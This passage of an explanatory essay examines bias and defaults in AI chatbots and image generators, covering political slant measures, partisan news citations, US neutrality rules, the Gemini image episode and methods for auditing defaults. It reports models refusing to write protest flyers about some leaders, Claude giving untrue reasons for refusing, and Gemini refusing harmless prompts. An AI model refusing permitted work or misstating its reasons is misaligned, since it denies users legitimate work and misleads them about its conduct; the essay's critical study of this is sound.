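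The measures can therefore rank models differently. Readers saw xAI's models as among the most slanted, but xAI's Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test later that year. The versions differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. But one model could write equally well for both sides on request and still seem left-wing when asked its opinion.

Perceived slant is still worth measuring because it affects whether people trust and use a chatbot, but measuring it can't replace checking what the answer says.

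### Refusing to criticize some leaders

A refusal can leave out one side completely. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether models criticize some governments more readily than others. In March 2026, researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places, five that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

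The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of those laws apply. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16%. Grok 4 Fast refused nothing in either group, so a model doesn't have to behave this way. (The report's text and one of its tables give conflicting figures for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models.)

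The reasons the models gave were often untrue. Claude refused all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, once on the grounds that it couldn't criticize him "or any other specific political leader". But it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user can test such an explanation by sending the same request with another leader's name.

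The Board doesn't claim to know the cause. The models may have absorbed the laws' effects from their training data, or developers may have restricted them. A flyer could also put a protester in more danger in Saudi Arabia than in Chile, and the models mentioned this in some refusals. A simple explanation based on local law doesn't fit Taiwan, which protects political speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places.

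The refusals don't show that the models approve of restrictive governments. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the models refused equally often for restrictive and permissive governments (41%), and when they did answer, they were more likely to support the permissive ones. A test of opinions alone would have missed the difference in refusals, so it helps to also ask a chatbot to make something.

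The language of the question can also affect the answer. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

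An answer can cite a source and still omit the source's political ties. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots on questions about the 2026 midterms. The questions involved 12 sites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a site it cited as partisan.

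| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

If each chatbot gave 24 of the 168 answers, as the percentages suggest, the Wilson interval is about 51% to 85% for ChatGPT and 15% to 49% for Grok. The chatbots in between are too close to rank. NewsGuard built its questions around these sites, so the 48.2% probably overstates how often they appear in answers about elections generally. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

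Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more often during the period. So a chatbot with no political leaning could still give slanted answers, because one side has published more pages for it to find.

A later test by NPR, the American public radio network, shows how such a page can affect an answer. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT's answers drew on sites of unknown origin, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited at least one of these sites in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean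 McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

A reader who opened the link and looked at the site's other stories would have noticed this in a minute. Ownership can take longer to find. The Alaska Independent and the Alaska Navigator, for instance, come from opposing political networks, but a reader couldn't tell that from their names.

Using a search engine instead of a chatbot doesn't necessarily avoid bad sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, found that search results offered only false information more often than chatbots repeated false claims or failed to challenge them. Chatbots cited state-controlled media about as often as search engines linked to it.

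### The US rules on neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies how to apply it. Any language model they buy has to follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model gives truthful answers to factual questions, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty.
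- Ideological neutrality: the model is a nonpartisan tool, and its developers don't intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

New contracts must include these principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report violations. Sellers have to supply basic documents about the model and a way to send feedback. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, and the memo gives paired political prompts as an example of such a test. An agency can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation.

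The rules don't cover national security systems or directly govern the chatbots the public uses. They were still in use in May 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) included them in its purchasing guidance. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

The memo sets no passing score. Its rule for developers covers only judgements they encode intentionally, so a default learned from training data might not break it, even if that default affected every answer. The broader demand that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" might cover such a default, but an agency would first need a way to measure it.

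A government has good reasons to want neutral tools. It serves people of every party, and many of its employees might rely on the same model, so a small slant could influence a lot of work. Hall's study also suggests that people put more trust in answers that seem neutral.

The main difficulty is that people don't agree on what neutrality is. Anthropic says that political bias has no agreed definition or measure. Truthfulness and neutrality can also conflict, since a truthful answer may seem partisan to people who dispute the facts, and a model could seem more neutral by presenting a settled question as open. Hall adds that a neutral stance may favour the status quo, for example if a chatbot answers every proposal for change with equal arguments for and against. He also considers letting people choose among models with different politics. No single company would then set values for everybody,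 but users might hear only what they already believe.

Enforcement is also a problem because the officials who decide which answers are ideological have their own political interests. The memo lets agencies ask whether a developer changed a model to comply with another government's regulations, but it doesn't include the same question about US federal regulations. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the policy's premise speculative and contrasts it with the refusals the Oversight Board had documented.

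The disclosure requirements are easier to defend than the demand for neutrality, because people who disagree about what counts as neutral can still read a system prompt, or run the same paired prompts and compare the results.

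## Deciding whether a default is a fault and correcting it

A count can show that an image generator usually draws a young woman when someone asks for a tenant, but not whether it should. That depends on what standard the images are compared with, and people can reasonably choose different standards.

### Five standards

- Equal shares: every group or side gets the same amount.
- The relevant population: the output matches the make-up of a real group of people.
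- The source record: the output matches a document or the historical facts.
- Expert consensus: the output matches what most specialists have concluded.
- The user's purpose: the output suits the job it is for.

In the housing charity's 80 images of tenants, 55 of the 75 people whose gender was clear were women (73%), and nobody looked over 60. The boxes and keys suggested moving in, although the leaflet is about moving out. Suppose that 70% of the charity's clients are women and 20% are over 60. Suppose also that a chatbot answers "What is causing climate change?" with nine sentences on greenhouse gases from human activity and one on natural causes, and that a quarter of the public thinks climate change is mostly natural.

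| Standard | Pictures of tenants | Answer on climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Fault: too many women | Fault: natural causes get a tenth of the space |
| Relevant population | Gender is about right, but older people are missing | Fault: a tenth of the space for a quarter of the public |
| Source record | Doesn't apply, because the tenants aren't real | Applies only if the user supplied a document |
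| Expert consensus | Doesn't apply | No fault |
| User's purpose | Fault: the people are moving in | No fault for a pupil learning the science, but a fault for someone studying why people doubt it |

The request often suggests a standard for judging the default. An answer to a factual question can be checked against expert consensus, and a picture of a real event against the historical record. When pictures represent a group, its actual make-up is a sensible starting point, but someone still has to choose the group (the charity's clients or all the city's tenants). Matching a population can also be the wrong aim. A leaflet encouraging girls to become aerospace engineers, for example, has good reason to show a higher proportion of women than the profession employs. If the charity needs only one picture, it can't reproduce the group's proportions, so the picture's purpose matters more.

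It is best to choose the standard before counting. Afterwards, it is tempting to pick one that gives the verdict you wanted.

### When balance misleads

Adding viewpoints can make an answer worse. If the chatbot gave natural causes half the space, it would cover more opinions but misrepresent the evidence. To avoid this false balance, Sorensen and colleagues reserve Overton pluralism for questions without an established answer.

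The usual objection is that somebody has to decide which questions are settled. Daffara and colleagues note that sorting texts into "biased" and "unbiased" arguably assumes that neutral, factual texts exist. Experts can also agree on something false. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and a summary of their consensus would have left out the bacterium that causes many ulcers.

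The reply is right that calling a question settled is a choice, but some choices have much better support than others. A conclusion that separate research teams reached by different methods deserves more trust than one agency's statement or an opinion poll. It also helps to separate questions of fact from questions that also depend on values and forecasts. An answer can state the cause of global warming plainly and still give several views on whether to tax carbon. If a reader needs to know about a view that experts reject, the answer can explain who holds it and why experts reject it, without giving it equal weight.

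### Letting the user set the target

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) presents target-based prompting, a system that makes the user's standard explicit for images.

1. The user chooses a target, which can be equal shares, statistics for a country or the world, or their own figures.
2. If the user wants statistics, a language model looks them up and gives its sources and a confidence score. In an example for doctors, it returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other.
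3. If it finds no reliable figures, as with "a smiling person", the system uses equal shares of six skin tones unless the user sets something else.
4. The system writes a prompt for each group and divides the images among the prompts in the target proportions.
5. Software measures skin tone in the finished images.

When the target is a mix of skin tones, the distance from it is

error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

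where pᵢ is group i's share of the images and qᵢ is its target share. The same sum works for other attributes. Suppose the charity wants pictures for its website in which 40% of tenants are under 30, 40% are aged 30 to 59 and 20% are older. Its first batch was 82%, 18% and 0%, which gives an error of about 0.26. If it asks for the three age groups separately and gets 45%, 37% and 18%, the error falls to 0.004.

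Nizam and Davis tested a correction that aimed for equal shares of light, medium and dark skin in generated pictures of 30 occupations. With their main model, a version of Stable Diffusion, it reduced the average error from 0.129 to 0.030, roughly like moving from a 62/19/19 split to a 48/26/26 split. Two earlier correction methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, did worse than no correction (0.378 and 0.335) because they produced mostly dark-skinned people. Nizam and Davis attribute this to markedness. Captions seldom mention light skin, so image generators respond strongly to "dark skin" and hardly at all to "light skin".

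All four image generators in the study are old, and the language model can return wrong statistics. Nizam and Davis also didn't test whether naming a group changed the clothes or the setting, which is a risk given the rose gold laptops that generators drew "for women". Stating a target lets other people see and dispute it, but doesn't justify it, since a user could choose one that excludes a group.

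### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app, about three weeks after launching the feature. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Gemini had drawn racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the images often downplayed or ignored White people.

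Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts. Showing a range was reasonable for football players, but a picture of Wehrmacht soldiers should follow the historical record.

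Friedrich and colleagues built a test, DivBench, that penalizes both too little variety and variety in the wrong place. It has 60 prompts. Twenty leave gender and race open ("farmer"), 20 fix the gender ("pope") and 20 restrict the race ("samurai"). The two scores are

precision = correct attributes shown / all attributes shown

recall = correct attributes shown / all correct attributes.

A generator loses precision when it draws people the prompt rules out, such as female popes, and loses recall when it leaves out people the prompt allows, such as farmers who aren't white men. Eight of the nine generators tested, including DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 3, had high precision but low recall. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall but often changed attributes that the prompt had fixed. The test's answer key also involves judgement. For example, it restricts the race of a "roman legionary", although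 Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and Syria.

The best remedy tested was to have a language model identify the attributes a prompt leaves open and rewrite the prompt accordingly. The rewrite can still be wrong. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), most language models handled "king of England" correctly, but three of the four kings generated from Mistral's rewrites were female.

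Google's later generators seem to have stopped making the 2024 mistake without achieving the variety the tuning was meant to produce. Imagen 3 rarely added attributes that didn't fit, but it showed a narrow range of people. In Balestrio's January 2026 test, Gemini drew a woman for 99% of requests for "a person".

### Corrections, from least effort to most

A general reminder that AI can be biased is a weak correction, since vague warnings had no effect in the experiments on persuasion. The options below change the answer or give the reader something to check.

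The easiest way to correct a default is to state the choice that the request left open. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Prompts Don't Say*, using 60 requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now old models. The models' accuracy on a requirement fell by an average of 22.6% when the prompt didn't mention it. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement almost every time, and were especially good at guessing format. They guessed only 22.9% of requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather.

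Stating every requirement in one prompt doesn't work well either. Models met 98.7% of requirements when prompts gave them one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when a prompt listed 19. It is better to state the two or three details that would change the answer, and to make them specific. Asking for a "helpful assistant" changed the assumed country little, so a tenant should name their country. Software can also add missing details, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a system that improved answers by rewriting users' instructions. But the software then selects the details instead of the user, who may not see them.

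A user who doesn't know what their prompt left unspecified can ask the model to list its assumptions or to ask a question first. Models seldom do either unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was when *MasterChef Junior* starts in 2018, which depends on the country. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

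Telling a model to ask clarifying questions before it answers only partly solves the problem. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models with such instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Training models to ask works better, but only developers can do it. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) reports that training made models' questions more targeted and their answers more accurate.

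Good questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the chatbot asked two questions about their preferences before answering. The answers consisted of paragraphs written in advance by language models and checked by the researchers. Two of the three answers each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by offering installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

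| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered a chatbot's questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They were most likely to accept a flawed answer when the flaw was in a part the questions had covered (60%, compared with 43% for other parts). It is therefore worth checking the result against the original requirements, starting with the topics the chatbot asked about.

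Several distinct answers take a little longer to read than one, but asking for them shows much of the variety that a model's default hides. When the request is for advice, it helps to say how the answers should differ, such as one for a tenant living alone and one for a joint tenant.

Supplying sources takes more work. When Su and Cardie gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models became even less likely to ask for clarification. Someone who pastes in a guide to English law when their flat is in Scotland could get a confident answer based on the wrong country's law. Links in an answer can also help. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, but in their own experiment people opened a source for fewer than half the answers.

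A second model can catch some errors, but it should come from a different developer because models share many defaults. Using a different developer's model also matters for grading, as Yang and colleagues warn that LLM graders can favour models from their own family.

Consulting a person takes the most effort and makes most sense when a mistake could do serious harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to leave definitive legal, medical and financial advice to licensed professionals. None of these studies measured how often a professional catches what a model leaves out, but a housing adviser can ask whose names are on the tenancy agreement, which a tenant may not know is important. If the problem is framing, someone from the group the text describes may help more than a professional.

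### Retesting after a correction

Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot the standing instruction "Assume I live in England". To test it, they ask "What is a tenant's notice period?" 20 times with the instruction and 20 times without, alternating on the same day so that an update can't affect only one set. American law appears in 14 answers without the instruction and two with it. The Wilson intervals are 48–85% and 3–30%, so the instruction clearly helps, but American law could still appear in up to 30% of answers.

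The tenant should also test a case where the correction shouldn't apply, such as "My sister rents in Berlin. How much notice must she give?" If the chatbot answers with English law, the instruction needs an exception. Google's tuning failed this kind of test. The tenant should then check that other answers haven't got worse, since a correction can replace one default with another.

### Recording an audit

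Other people can repeat a test only if they know exactly how it was done. Here is a record of the tenant's 20 runs with the instruction:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Full name shown in the app's model menu |
| Date | 3 December 2026 |
| App or developer interface | Phone app, free plan |
| Instructions | "Assume I live in England"; the provider's system prompt is unknown |
| Memory and web search | Both off |
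| Exact prompt | "What is a tenant's notice period?" |
| Number of runs | 20, each in a new chat, with none discarded |
| Coding rule | "American" if the answer gives American rules first or gives no others |
| Standard of comparison | The user's purpose: the law for a tenant in England |
| Result | 2 American, 17 English, 1 comparing several countries |

When the model is queried through the developer interface, the record should also include the temperature and the full system prompt. Keeping the answers themselves lets other people apply a different coding rule to them.

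The record should mention the task too, because it can change the result more than rewording does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Their choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two of these settings. With no task, all five models favoured richer countries of the "Global North" more than they did on average across the settings. An audit that uses only bare questions may therefore misjudge how a model behaves when asked to write an article.

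### Why results expire

A chatbot can change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four changes to ChatGPT's "Instant" model between 22 January and 16 March 2026, including one to the system prompt that sets its personality. In January OpenAI also accidentally lowered another model's "Extended" thinking time and didn't restore it until 4 February, so an audit from those weeks would have tested an unintended setting. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued on newer models. Some paying users also switch to a smaller model when they reach a usage limit, which could happen during a long series of runs.

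Updates are especially likely to affect behavior the prompt doesn't specify. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. Performance fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim. Because an audit of defaults covers these unstated choices, its results go out of date sooner than those of a test of whether a model follows instructions.

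Personalization also limits how far a result applies, since the answers in an audit with memory off are closer to what a new user sees than to what someone sees after a year of using the app. People who rely on a personalized chatbot can run a few prompts with memory on and then off to see whether the answers differ.

An old audit is still useful as a list of prompts to run again. Repeating the most important ones after each announced update, and every few months otherwise, will show whether the full audit needs to be redone.

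### Who should do what

Users know their purpose, so they are best placed to say which country and reader the answer is for and what kind of answer they need, but they can't be responsible for instructions hidden from them.

An organization that builds a chatbot into its service chooses the system prompt and should test the chatbot with that prompt in place. For example, if a housing charity's system prompt says to keep answers short, the charity should check whether short answers leave out joint tenancies. The organization should also choose the standard of comparison, preferably with the people the service affects, and keep the audit record. Neumann and colleagues argue that audits should cover system prompts, although there may be no single party well placed to understand all the instructions.

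Providers control the model and can disclose the most. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points" for when nobody has stated a preference. A user's manner can shift the tone, but only an explicit instruction should override objectivity. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover unintended slant or apps that other companies build on its models.

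The *Model Spec* keeps the text of system prompts private by default, but says a model must not quietly follow hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and the user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. Instructions that the developer has explicitly marked as confidential are an exception, although these are the ones a user would most want to know about. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so users can read those instructions, but they can't see what the model learned in training.

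A published specification also gives outsiders something to test. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included a guideline that models should state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Guidelines are the easiest kind of rule to override. GPT-4.1, released two months later, hardly ever asked a question in Su and Cardie's test.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 text prompts to measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. OpenAI wrote the rules and the prompts, and its own model graded the responses. The percentages also don't reflect how often each situation comes up or how much it matters. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how a chatbot will behave, especially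 since the specification leaves out memory and other parts of the product.
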